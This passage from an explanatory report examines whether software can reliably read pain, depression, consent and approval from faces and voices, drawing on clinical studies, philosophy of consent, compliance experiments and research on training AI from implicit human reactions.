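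Regulators have accepted the app for this narrow use. FDA's *PainChek (PainChek Adult)* (2025) classifies it as a prescription device under a new category, pain assessment software for adults who cannot communicate. Care homes were using it long before that. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* draws on more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

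A version for babies uses facial signs alone. The 2025 review *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* cites a study in which this version was about 91% accurate for babies having immunisations. An injection is close to the ideal case for such software because everyone knows when the needle goes in. But a baby who has been in intensive care for a week may be in pain at any time, and may be too ill or tired to grimace.

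### Listening for depression

Depression may last for months and has no single physical cause, and doctors diagnose it largely from what patients tell them. Companies nevertheless hope to screen for it by analysing speech, because many people with depression never receive a diagnosis.

Small studies suggest that depression can change how people sound. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* summarises one in which software estimated a 70% probability that patients with depression sounded sad, compared with 25% for patients who had recovered and 23% for healthy people. The study had only 40 patients, so the margins of error were wide (38% to 90% for those with depression).

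Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used 2,007 real phone calls between US health plan members and their case managers. Case managers asked the questions in a standard depression questionnaire during each call, and the researchers used the answers to eight of them, the PHQ-8, as ground truth. They cut the questionnaire out of the recordings, developed their model on 1,336 calls and tested it on the other 671. The AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.83, depending on how severe the depression had to be to count.

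That is a respectable result on ordinary calls, and the model performed about equally well across ages, sexes and levels of social disadvantage. But its estimates were off by an average of 4.1 points on the questionnaire's 24-point scale. Judging by how widely the scores varied, guessing the average score for everyone would have been off by about 5 points.

The model used words as well as sound, so the result doesn't show how much the tone of voice contributed. Its transcripts included the case manager's side of the conversation. A case manager who had just heard worrying answers might have offered a therapist's number, and the model could have learned from that. Some of the researchers worked for Ellipsis Health, which owns the model.

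An AUC of 0.8 can correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of 72.5% each, as in the balanced row of the earlier table on hidden objections. At those rates, 72.5% of flagged callers would be depressed if half of all callers were, but only 23% would be if one in ten were. Callers in this study had an average PHQ-8 score of 10.9, in the moderate range, so depression was far more common among them than it would be among users of an ordinary assistant.

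A voice model's measured accuracy can depend as much on the questionnaire it is checked against as on the people tested. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* describes a model that researchers applied to pregnant women. Its AUC was 0.645 against a questionnaire that concentrates on mood and thoughts, but 0.510, practically guessing, against the PHQ-8 with the same women and recordings. The PHQ-8 also asks about bodily symptoms such as tiredness, which pregnancy can cause without depression. A second model, trained on pregnant women, did no better than chance on any group.

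These scores don't show that software can detect suicide risk from a voice. Karlin and colleagues left out the questionnaire's ninth question, which asks about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, because nobody could follow up a worrying answer in an old recording. A person can be at risk without scoring high on the other eight questions, and most people who do score high are not about to harm themselves.

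Kintsugi, the best-known company in this field, claimed to detect signs of depression and anxiety from 20 seconds of speech. It told a meeting of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had compared its model with clinicians' diagnostic interviews, which are a stronger reference test than a questionnaire. In early 2026 the company announced that it was shutting down after spending $30 million, and released its model for anyone to use. Its slides refer to an FDA submission, but *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market Without Burning Your Runway* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says that Kintsugi never filed one, despite spending $16 million on regulatory work. The closure doesn't prove that the model was inaccurate, but the product never passed the regulatory review that PainChek did.

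The FDA has authorised few digital tools for diagnosing mental illness. Its staff have listed the risks of such tools, including inaccurate results and delays in noticing a crisis. A delay is especially likely if someone sees a reassuring score and so doesn't ask the patient how they feel.

### Distress that does not show

So far the software has mostly had a visible grimace or an audible change to detect, but many people in distress show neither. Prkachin and Hammal report that a significant proportion of people in pain studies show no behavioural sign of pain. Some are stoical, and some don't want to worry their families. A terrified person may freeze and look calm or even willing. Parkinson's disease or facial palsy can stop strong feelings from showing on the face.

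People can hide pain fairly well. Zanelli and colleagues' clips show volunteers whose hands the researchers had pricked with a fine wire, causing light to moderate pain. The volunteers reacted naturally in one session, tried to show nothing in another, and pretended to be in pain when they felt none in a third. The neutral clips show people who felt only a light touch.

| What the person was doing | Intensity of expression (0 to 10) | Pain that viewers thought the person felt (0 to 10) |
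|---|---|---|
| Faking pain | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Reacting naturally to pain | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Hiding pain | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Feeling a light touch | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Software that ranked pain by the strength of the expression would put people faking pain at the top and people hiding real pain near the bottom. The viewers did better, scoring hidden pain more than twice as high as a light touch, so some sign of the pain must have been visible. But the clips were close-ups of faces against a plain background, and the researchers had chosen the ones that three evaluators rated most consistently. Hidden pain would be harder to detect for a tired nurse at the end of a bed, or through a laptop camera in poor light.

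Distress can also cause behaviour that people mistake for something else. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* reports that an Australian service advising on difficult behaviour in people with dementia found pain in 65.6% of the cases referred to it. Those in pain were more often aggressive or agitated. An emotion classifier might label such a patient "angry", and a doctor might prescribe a sedating drug when the patient needs a painkiller.

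A pained face is therefore stronger evidence of pain than a calm face is of its absence. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients (40%) are in pain, about the share identified at rest with PAINAD in London. Suppose half of them show it, and 5% of the other patients look pained for some other reason. Then 230 patients look pained, and 200 of them (87%) are in pain. Of the 770 who look calm, 200 (26%) are also in pain.

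Prkachin and Hammal describe facial expression as a late signal, so pain that shows on a face is probably serious and staff should act on it. They also warn against ruling out pain when the face does not show it. A patient who has no pain may still be lonely or frightened about going home, and neither the pain index nor PainChek's facial scan measures that.

Staff can learn more about whether a calm-looking patient is in pain by watching them after they move. In Sampson and colleagues' study, both PainChek and PAINAD found more pain after patients had moved from a bed to a chair or shifted position. A woman with a broken hip may look peaceful while she lies still, so a nurse who doubts that she is comfortable can help her turn over and then check her face again.

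## Do outward signs of agreement show consent?

A nurse would normally ask a patient before helping her turn over to check for pain. A grimace is evidence of how the patient feels, but a yes also changes what the nurse is allowed to do. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) illustrates this with a borrowed car. Once the owner agrees to lend it, the borrower no longer has a duty to leave it alone. Taking it may still be wrong for another reason, perhaps because the owner's family needs it that week.

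Philosophers broadly accept this account of what consent does, but they disagree about what the owner has to do to give it. The answer affects whether a camera or a microphone could detect consent.

### Where consent happens

According to the mental view, consent happens entirely in a person's mind. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty, 2019) describes several versions, which their supporters developed mainly for sexual consent. Heidi Hurd thinks consenting means intending the act to happen, while Peter Westen thinks it means acquiescing in the act. Larry Alexander thinks it means intending to give up any complaint about the act, and Kimberly Ferzan thinks it means deciding that the act is "ok with me".

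According to the behavioural view, consent requires outward behaviour. Dougherty thinks it always requires public behaviour, which must communicate the decision when the stakes are high. Other supporters disagree about whether behaviour is enough by itself or must come with the right attitude. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* counts the combination of behaviour and attitude as a third position. The behaviour need not be speech. *Permissive consent* accepts a wide range of acts, and Renzo mentions nodding and opening a door.

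Suppose Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, but Jim comes anyway. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, think that consent exists in cases like this, even though Jim never received the invitation. Dougherty replies that Jane expressed her decision publicly when she spoke to Ken, and that a party is a low-stakes matter.

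Renzo's own example doesn't include even that much behaviour. A father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. He can't reach his son but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks the father has consented, but admits that many people will disagree. Dougherty doubts that more examples will help, because philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about the same case.

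Both sides have also argued by analogy. One side compares consent to a promise, which has to be communicated, so perhaps consent does too. The other compares it to abandoning property. Alexander and Ferzan think people can do that just by deciding to, so perhaps they can consent that way too. Renzo objects that each analogy assumes what it is supposed to prove, and asks instead why being able to consent is valuable.

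Renzo argues that consent serves two people. It lets the person consenting shape her own life, and it lets the other person act without the risk of wronging her. The first purpose is a reason not to require that her message arrive, since an email giving permission could end up in a spam filter. The second gives the other person a strong interest in knowing what she has decided. Renzo concludes that full consent requires one person to have the right state of mind and the other to be sensitive to it, but doesn't require communication. If the other person acts without that sensitivity, the consent is "defective", and that person may still owe an apology or an explanation.

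### What a nod or a smile could be

The three main positions differ on how to treat the same movement of the head or face. In the table's example, the assistant has asked the user whether to send an email.

| View | What consent consists of | A deliberate nod in reply | A smile that just happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | A decision or attitude | Evidence of consent | Weaker evidence of consent |
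| Behavioural | An outward act | Can be the consent itself | Not consent |
| Combined | An attitude and an act | The act, and evidence of the attitude | At most, evidence of the attitude |

On the behavioural view, software that detects a nod does much the same job as software that transcribes the word "yes". It has to establish that the user nodded on purpose and was answering the assistant, not a colleague at the door, but it doesn't have to infer what she feels. A smile at a well-turned sentence doesn't count as consent because she wasn't using it to answer anything.

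The mental view is more favourable to reading faces. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, argues that outward signs are evidence of consent but not part of it. If so, a facial expression can in principle be evidence, just as a word can. In a hypothetical example, 950 of 1,000 users are willing to send their emails, and 60% of the willing users smile, compared with 30% of the others. Of the 585 users who smile, 570 are willing, so a smile raises the chance of consent from 95% to 97%.

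That is relevant but weak evidence. The mental state that matters on this view is also a decision about an act, which can be hard to infer from someone's mood. Renzo's view gives perceptiveness a larger moral role than the others do, since full consent depends on it, but the other person must still be sensitive to the decision.

Someone can also be mistaken about consent without being at fault. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) apply tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as unwanted touching, to robots. They describe a man who ends a successful business meeting by shaking a woman's hand before she can react, not knowing that she objects to touching. She has not consented, but he reasonably believes that she has, which the law calls apparent consent. He could not use this defence if he knew of her objection.

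Perhaps a smile could at least make it reasonable to believe that someone consents. In the abstract of a talk on sexual consent, the philosopher Julia Stubbs argues that a reasonable belief in consent must be a belief that the other person would say yes if asked, here and now, about the specific further act. Kissing can be some evidence of that but usually isn't enough. By the same standard, a user's pleasure at the first paragraph of a draft would be some evidence that she would agree to send it, but weaker evidence that she would agree to copy in the whole mailing list.

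### Would a perfect reader of emotion know?

Whichever view is right, consent makes an act permissible only if the person is competent, informed and free to refuse, and only for the act she has in mind. Even if software could always detect exactly what a person feels, it would still have trouble determining whether each of these conditions is met.

The law usually judges competence by age and mental capacity. A drunk user may be sincerely delighted with a furious email to her client, and a child may be just as delighted with an expensive purchase, but their delight is little evidence that they are able to make the decision.

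Whether a person is informed depends on what she knows and what others have told her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what doctors must disclose: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. Even after a full explanation, many people who join medical trials wrongly think the trial is meant mainly to benefit them. This misunderstanding might make them look calm and hopeful.

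Fear is relevant to whether a choice is free, but frightened patients can still consent. Someone who gave in to a threat last week may now feel only tired.

An outward sign of agreement may not show which act the person is permitting. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a guest arriving at an expensive restaurant. The head waiter approaches and asks, "May I?", and the guest holds out his arms. He has agreed to let the waiter take his coat, but not to let the waiter pat him down, as a guard might at an airport.

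Emotions are about things, so a defender of emotion reading could fairly object that perfect software would detect that the user was pleased about sending this email to these people, and perhaps that she was afraid of her manager. Such software would be inferring her beliefs and intentions as well as her feelings, which is far beyond anything researchers have tested.

Even complete knowledge of a patient's mind would not always show whether she has given valid consent. Two patients could have identical thoughts and feelings, and both believe that an operation carries little risk, when one surgeon has told the truth and the other has lied. Only the first patient has given valid consent, and nothing in either patient's mind or face could reveal which one she is. This argument succeeds for whether consent is informed. It is weaker for whether consent is voluntary, because people usually know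 when someone has threatened them, and a perfect mind reader could find the threat among their thoughts.

The argument also applies to words. A nurse who hears "yes" can't be sure that the patient understood the question or felt free to say no. But when asking, the nurse can say what will be done, explain the risks and check that the patient understands, none of which a camera pointed at the patient's face does. So no outward sign guarantees valid consent, and spoken consent depends heavily on the conversation around it.

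### Agreeing without being willing

In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns used a request that most people would find intrusive to test how badly agreement can mislead. They brought 203 students into a laboratory. An experimenter asked 103 of them, "can you please unlock your phone and hand it to me?", and explained that the phone would leave the room for a moment so that the experimenter could "check for some things". The other 100 only imagined the request and predicted what they would do.

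| | Share handing over the phone |
|---|---|
| What students did when asked | 97% |
| What other students predicted they would do | 28% |
| What those students thought a reasonable person would do | 14% |

Most of those who complied gave little sign of reluctance. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 of the 103 handed over their phones without hesitating, and another 15 hesitated but said nothing. Twenty-eight asked at least one question, often just to clarify the instruction, as in "Unlock it?" Only two expressed unease, scepticism or an objection, and three refused.

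Afterwards, the students who had faced the request rated how free they had felt to refuse. They averaged 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other group had predicted an average of 4.1. Some students may really not have minded, since the average was near the middle of the scale. But Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) report in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* that in earlier studies using this method, people overwhelmingly complied while saying they would have preferred not to.

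The experimenters' notes can't rule out that software would have detected discomfort the experimenters missed. But the notes do show that in many cases an observer in the same room, looking straight at the person, would have had little evidence of discomfort.

In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Among the students who faced the request, 83% of those told this complied, compared with 90% of those not told, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the students who received the message, 81% understood that they could refuse without a penalty. Sommers and Bohns concluded that people comply because refusing is socially awkward, and that telling them their rights doesn't remove the awkwardness.

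High compliance extends beyond students, who might be unusually obliging towards researchers. Police in Los Angeles asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search during six months of 2006, and all but three agreed. Members of the public, offered a cash bonus for accuracy, guessed on average that 65% had agreed. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), Sommers and Bohns asked some people to let them read through the search histories on their phones, and asked others to imagine the request. Only 27% of those who imagined it said they would agree, but 92% of those who faced it did. The same gap appeared for requests to search people's bags, and in a more representative sample.

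Schlund and colleagues then changed how the experimenter asked. Some participants heard only that they could refuse, while others also heard what to say, such as "I'd rather not." In two experiments with 497 people, those given the words felt freer to refuse (4.7 against 4.3 in the first, and 4.8 against 4.5 in the second). Slightly fewer of them complied (70% against 80%, and 78% against 83%), but both differences could have been due to chance.

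A few words spoken by the experimenter changed how free people felt, though the effect was small. Two people could hand over their phones in the same way but have felt more or less free to refuse, partly because of how someone had asked them. Software that analysed only the person answering would miss that cause.

Going along with a sexual act can conceal strong unwillingness. In the interviews for *Young Women's Attitudes and Concerns Regarding Pornography and Their Sexual Experiences*, every participant described going along with a sexual practice she disliked, which the man had started without warning or discussion. Only one had told her partner to stop, and only once. Some said nothing because they thought the practice was a normal part of sex. Interviews like these can't show how common the experience is.

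Some people also freeze during a sexual assault and cannot move or speak, a reaction known as tonic immobility, so stillness or silence is not evidence of agreement. People sometimes misread ambiguous behaviour, such as friendliness, as a sign of sexual interest. A sharper camera would not solve either problem, because neither comes mainly from failing to see the behaviour clearly.

### Software that detects agreement

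Researchers have been building systems to recognise agreement for many years. In *Modeling hidden dynamics of multimodal cues for spontaneous agreement and disagreement recognition*, Bousmalis, Morency and Pantic showed that software could recognise spontaneous agreement and disagreement from nonverbal cues alone. Later systems have worked with more natural conversations.

*Backchannel Detection and Agreement Estimation from Video with Transformer Networks* (2023) used recordings of 24 group discussions on controversial topics. Backchannels are brief signals that listeners give while someone else is talking, such as a nod or "mm-hm". The software analysed ten seconds of video to estimate how much agreement a backchannel expressed towards the speaker. Annotators' ratings served as the correct answers, so someone who nodded along to avoid an argument could count as agreeing.

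A nod may not express agreement. *Head, posture, and full-body gestures in unscripted dyadic conversations in noise* (2025) describes nodding as a signal of "reception and agreement", and a listener in a noisy room may nod just to show that she has heard. The paper also notes that a head shake usually means disagreement but can express confusion or uncertainty, and that its meaning depends on culture. Where a shake means "yes", a detector trained elsewhere could mistake agreement for disagreement.

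In *Negation Beyond the Verbal Channel*, Hammerla, Schrottenbacher and Mehler (2026) looked for signs of "no" in 27 German-language interviews held in virtual reality. Headsets tracked the participants' faces, gaze, heads, bodies and hands. The researchers found 964 negation words, about 80% of them *nicht* ("not"), and paired each with another word the same speaker had said nearby. They then tested whether software could tell the moments around negations from the moments around the other words, without any sound or transcript.

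The best AUC was 0.75. Mouth shapes can't explain all of this, because movements between two and two and a half seconds before the word still gave an AUC of 0.65. The listener's behaviour also contained some information, though less than the speaker's. So people's faces and bodies change around a "not", often before they say it.

But a negation is different from a refusal. "I don't mind" contains a negation but gives permission, while "stop" is a refusal without one. Negations made up half the moments in the test, but only about one word in 60 in the interviews as a whole. At the accuracy measured in the test, nearly all the alarms in continuous speech would therefore be false.

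Mixed feelings may be closer to what an assistant needs to notice. For *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025), three experts in behavioural science marked where people in videos seemed ambivalent or hesitant. They recorded the cues in the face, body, voice and words, and highlighted places where these conflicted. A person saying "yes" in a doubtful voice would be an example. Software that learned to find such moments could prompt an assistant to ask a question.

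Consent also comes in more forms than "agree" and "disagree". Sarathy and colleagues describe a diner who holds a palm over her glass and says "not yet", which puts off the decision without refusing. She might also take back permission she gave earlier, or accept a refill only if it is a particular wine. A smile may come too late to give permission, as when a diner smiles to show she doesn't mind that a waiter has already picked up her plate. Sarathy and colleagues propose that robots learn to recognise such cues, but add that a robot would also need to know whether the person was competent, informed and acting voluntarily.

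No published study appears to have tested a system against an independent measure of consent. To run such a test, researchers would have to find out what each person had decided about a particular act, after making sure that she understood it and could refuse without embarrassment. The phone experiments suggest that this last condition would be the hardest to meet, and that researchers should probably collect the answers in private.

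### Stopping and authorising

People who care for babies or patients with advanced dementia often can't ask them for consent. Usually a relative or other representative decides for the patient, sometimes guided by instructions the patient wrote while still able to. Staff also watch how the patient reacts. If a researcher tries to take blood for a study and the patient pulls her arm away, the researcher should normally stop, even if the patient's daughter has signed the consent form. If the patient smiles instead, the researcher still needs the daughter's signature.

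The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's "No" to an intervention in the body often counts even when the patient lacks the capacity or information to authorise a "Yes". In its example, a competent man refuses a safe and beneficial operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts, and doctors have no time to correct him before it is too late to operate. His refusal is uninformed, but medical practice still forbids them to strap him down and operate.

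One explanation is that a yes has to remove the doctor's existing duty not to cut into someone, so it must meet all the conditions for consent, whereas a no leaves that duty in place. Another explanation, which the encyclopedia takes from David Enoch, is that people should have the final say over some matters even when they are poorly informed.

Wrongly inferring consent often does more harm than wrongly inferring refusal. If the researcher mistakes a twitch for a refusal, the study loses a blood sample, but if he mistakes a smile for permission, he puts a needle into someone who may not want it. As with the unwanted emails, a detector too unreliable to authorise the needle could still be reliable enough to give him reason to pause.

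Signs of reluctance can matter even when a person hasn't technically withdrawn permission. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a taxi driver taking a passenger through a part of town that she associates with a past trauma. She doesn't object, and the driver might have a legal defence. But if she closes her eyes or turns away from the window, he has a reason to offer another route.

The asymmetry has limits in emergencies. A bystander who pushes a child out of the path of a car has no time to ask for consent, and should not stop because the child struggles. In such cases, the law can presume that the person would have consented if asked. Likewise, a patient's grimace during urgent treatment may be a reason to relieve her pain but a poor reason to stop treating her.

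A harder objection is that the rule may deny people things they want. A man with advanced dementia may reach for a dog, or brighten whenever someone plays the piano. If carers act only on his refusals and never on his pleasure, he can refuse things but has no way to choose them. Cautious staff might keep him in his room because nobody has authorised an outing, or end an exercise class he enjoys because his face tightens with effort. Both mistakes would be easy to overlook, since he can't complain about what he missed.

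A representative deciding for someone can use that person's pleasure as evidence. If a man brightens at the piano every week, his daughter has good reason to arrange more music, though not to let researchers test a drug on him. Such reactions can also count for more when little is at stake. Sarathy and colleagues point out that a care robot that had to secure approval for every movement would burden the person it was helping, and Dougherty requires less for consent when the stakes are low.

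Reaching for something is also stronger evidence than looking content, because the man is responding to a particular object. A carer can use this by offering him a spoonful of ice cream and waiting. If he leans forward and opens his mouth, she feeds him, and if he turns his head away, she puts the spoon down.

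## What goes wrong when an assistant reads approval from a face or voice?

A carer who watches for an open mouth or a turned head while feeding someone gets an answer with every spoonful, without any extra effort from the person eating. Developers would like AI assistants to learn what users want with as little effort from the user. Asking "Shall I?" before every step interrupts the user, who may have wanted an assistant so that she could think about something else, while frowning at a bad draft takes her no extra effort.

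People also tire of giving explicit feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier studies in which people training software pressed the "good" and "bad" keys often at first and very rarely later. Their faces might still provide information after they stopped pressing keys. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people already scowl at robot vacuums and scold automatic doors without meaning to teach them anything.

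### Teaching Mario with a smile

Li and colleagues used a method called TAMER, in which software learns a task from a person's ratings instead of a built-in score. The person watches the software act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The software learns to predict how the person would rate each possible action and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating.

At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a software player of a Super Mario game while a camera filmed their faces. The player learned only from their key presses. But the researchers told some visitors that happy and sad faces would also count, and showed some a leaderboard that ranked their player against those of relatives or friends in the same room. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed from two seconds of video around each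 key press. They tested it only on people whose videos had not been used to train it.

| What visitors experienced | "Good" presses recognised | "Bad" presses recognised | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that faces counted | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the visitors' faces did show something about what they thought of Mario's behaviour. The ground truth was also better than in most emotion recognition tests, because each rating came from the person on camera at that moment.

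The test conditions made the network's task much easier, however. It processed only moments when someone had pressed a key, so it never had to determine whether an expression was related to Mario. The researchers also left 31 people out of their facial measurements because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum, all of which are common at a desk.

In a simulation, Li and colleagues then replaced every key press with the network's guess and trained the players again. For the groups in the first three rows of the table, the new players did only a little better than players trained on random ratings. For the last group, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 for players trained on error-free good-or-bad ratings. Both scores are low in a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level.

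The dip occurred partly because visitors moved on to teaching Mario tricks such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Players trained on the original key presses, which the software had weighted by strength, recovered from the dip, but players trained on plain good-or-bad ratings did not. A camera that classified a frown as "bad" without measuring how bad would lose the same information.

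### Watching a taxi earn money

The museum visitors knew that they were teaching. Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who weren't trying to teach, so they told 17 participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The participants watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew how much each event should please or annoy them.

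Six of the researchers first tried to read the reactions themselves. Each watched the participants' faces next to a version of the game that hid what the three objects were, then ranked the objects from best to worst. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is guessing and −1 is exactly backwards, they averaged 0.21. Only one, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance.

A neural network that used head movements and facial action units also ranked the objects better than chance, using new recordings of the same participants. In a live test, ten new people watched the taxi while the software updated its ranking from their reactions and changed how the taxi drove. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one driven at random.

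The most impressive test used a task the network had never seen, in which a robot arm put cans and other objects into a recycling bin. Cui and colleagues adapted the network to score the reactions of 14 of the original participants and averaged the scores for each of eight recorded attempts. The resulting ranking scored 0.70 on the same scale, so some of what the network had learned about reactions to a taxi also applied to reactions to a robot.

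Averaging over many people removes a lot of noise, which helps a company that wants to know which of its robot's habits annoy customers. But an assistant usually has one user, and it has to judge her reaction to one email. The people watching the taxi also had nothing else to look at and knew how much money every event would gain or lose them. Cui and colleagues say that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks, and that software would first have to work out whether a reaction was to something it did.

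### From experiments to products

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles, using reward signals decoded from people's brain activity. The arm learned much better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with a detailed reward designed for the task. This supports the general idea of learning from people's reactions, but a laptop can't measure brain activity. Hong and colleagues' robot, which matched its apology to the user's apparent mood, is closer to what a laptop could do with a camera.

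Companies already sell the parts for an assistant that reads faces and voices. Hume AI, a New York company, launched tools in October 2026 that score vocal expression on 414 labels and facial expression on 48, according to the company announcements in Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026). In November it added a service that answers a developer's own questions about a recording, such as "Does the customer sound frustrated?" One suggested use is identifying a caller who says they're fine "while sounding frustrated", which is almost the same as the case of the draft email.

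Hume AI's *Audio Decisions API*, the documentation for the November service, defines each probability as an estimate of the share of human raters who would give that answer. If a developer asks whether the user sounded happy with the draft and gets back 0.9, the model predicts that about nine in ten listeners would say yes. The company reports that the model matched a panel's average judgement 70.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for an individual listener. That makes it a good substitute for a listener, but listeners' ratings may not match the speaker's own, as El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues showed.

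Hume's training data are another reason for caution, because most of the emotion-labelled speech is performed and the facial images show people copying a reference expression. The company's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for an older tool that closed in June 2026, warned that scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing".

Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting for developers, "affective dialog", that adapts the style of Gemini's replies to the user's expression and tone. This use is modest, since a wrongly soothing reply does little harm. The guide also lists a limit of one video frame a second. Li and colleagues note that most expressions of felt emotion last between half a second and four seconds. At one frame a second, a half-second wince has an even chance of falling between two frames.

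In January 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to license Hume's technology and hire its chief executive, Alan Cowen, along with several engineers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. Cowen developed semantic space theory with Dacher Keltner. TechIntelPro's *Hume AI Names Andrew Ettinger CEO, Expands Partnerships* (2026) reports that the licence is non-exclusive, so Hume can still sell to others.

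Chinese companies are building similar features into tutors, earphones and companion robots. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report from that year's World AI Conference by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes a ring that tracks its wearer's emotional health and a tutor that adjusts its pace and wording to the student's mood. The reporter found that noise in the hall and speakers' chance expressions made the systems less stable and accurate.

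### Smiling at something else

Li and colleagues note that "someone might be smiling for any number of reasons" unrelated to the software, so an approving face may mislead. The user with the draft email may be smiling at a message from a friend, or reacting to the camera. When Hoque and colleagues piloted their study of frustration, many people laughed with embarrassment when they first looked into the camera, so the researchers added a second warm-up question. An assistant that asks for permission once, at the start of a session, might do so while its user is laughing for the same reason.

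Even when a user is reacting to the assistant, it may be unclear which action she is reacting to. Cui and colleagues point out that some reactions come after a variable delay, while others come before an event the person anticipates. Suppose an assistant finds a missing invoice, drafts an apology and adds the mailing list to the recipients within five seconds, and the user smiles a second later. She may be relieved about the invoice. If the software attributes the smile to the latest step, it will record that she approved of adding the mailing list, the only step she would have objected to.

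The researchers handled timing by giving their network a fixed window of video that extended past each event, so its judgement always came slightly late. That delay is acceptable for a taxi learning from past crashes, but an assistant that needs permission would have to wait for the person's reaction before acting, and it could ask a question in that time.

### Frustrated and polite smiles

Any detector that counted smiles as approval would have misread the smiles at Hoque and colleagues' broken web form, and adding the voice did not solve the problem. The researchers used five kinds of classifier to sort clips into frustration, delight and neutral from both facial and vocal measurements. The best score was 88% on acted clips but only 48% on natural ones, where labeling every clip neutral would have scored 38%. The 92% accuracy described earlier came from a narrower test of telling frustrated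 smiles from delighted ones.

That test used only 34 clips. The delighted smiles also lasted about 14 seconds on average, against 7 for the frustrated ones. The best classifier received each clip padded with zeros to a standard length, so it may have relied partly on duration. The tasks may explain some of the difference in length, because people watched a funny video of a laughing baby when they were delighted and filled in a form when they were frustrated. Timing still looks like the most promising way to tell such smiles apart, but software would have to track the face many times a second.

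The participants smiled at a form that kept rejecting their submissions, even though they were alone in the room. Hoque and colleagues suggest that smiling may help people cope, or that the participants were being polite to colleagues who would watch the recording. They also cite work by Alan Fridlund as evidence that people can behave socially towards an audience they only imagine. In that work, people watching a pleasant video smiled just as much when they believed friends were watching it elsewhere as when the friends were beside them.

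Users have more reason to be polite to an assistant with a name and a friendly voice than to a web form. A user may say "lovely, thanks" to end the exchange, as she would to a shop assistant who had brought the wrong size. Some of the people in Hoque's study began their complaints with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again. A system that judged approval from the first second or two would have misread them, and a fast response is one of the main things voice products advertise.

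### Approving before understanding

The people watching the taxi could see everything that mattered, because each crash happened on the screen and had a known penalty. But an assistant's user reacts only to the part of a proposed action that she has noticed. She may have heard "I'll tidy up the folder" without realising that tidying includes deleting old versions.

Even if she is sincere and the software reads her perfectly, her expression isn't evidence that she approves of the deletion. More sensitive software doesn't help, because she won't disapprove until Thursday, when she looks for the old version.

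People's reactions also depend on what they expected. Cui and colleagues assumed that people were reacting to what the taxi had just done or was about to do, and they note that their model leaves out changing expectations. A user whose assistant has bungled three emails in a row may look delighted with a mediocre fourth. Another user, who is used to excellent drafts, may look disappointed by an email that is better than that one, even though she is happy to send it.

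### Performing for the camera

Telling the museum visitors that their faces counted made them move their mouths more, and the network's accuracy rose by four or five percentage points. Li and colleagues expected this exaggeration, which is harmless in a game.

Reading approval from a face loses much of its appeal if users have to manage their expressions. A user who has to smile at the screen to get an email sent is giving explicit feedback again, and a smile is less precise than a button. She also can't relax, since a worried look about something else might hold up her work. After a few weeks she might learn to keep her face still while the assistant is busy, and developers would lose the reactions they hoped to collect without asking.

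People might also put on expressions or tones of voice to manipulate the system. Cui and colleagues raise this concern about machines that work among several people, such as a hospital robot that has to get through busy corridors without causing disruption. If the robot gave way to whoever looked most annoyed, people who stayed calm would wait longest. Similarly, an assistant that judged the mood of a meeting could end up following the most expressive person there.

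Unlike a spontaneous signal, a deliberate nod can count as a "yes", and so can a thumbs-up if the user and the assistant agree in advance that it means "send it".

### When the smile is the reward

So far the assistant has used reactions to decide about one action at a time. Developers can also use them to train the assistant, by rewarding whatever behaviour came before a smile or a warm tone. A mistaken reading then changes how the assistant later behaves with every user, not just whether it sends one email.

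The earlier invented example of 1,000 emails, 50 of them unwanted, shows what training would reward. If 60% of users smile at wanted emails and 30% at unwanted ones, the assistant gets 585 smiles.

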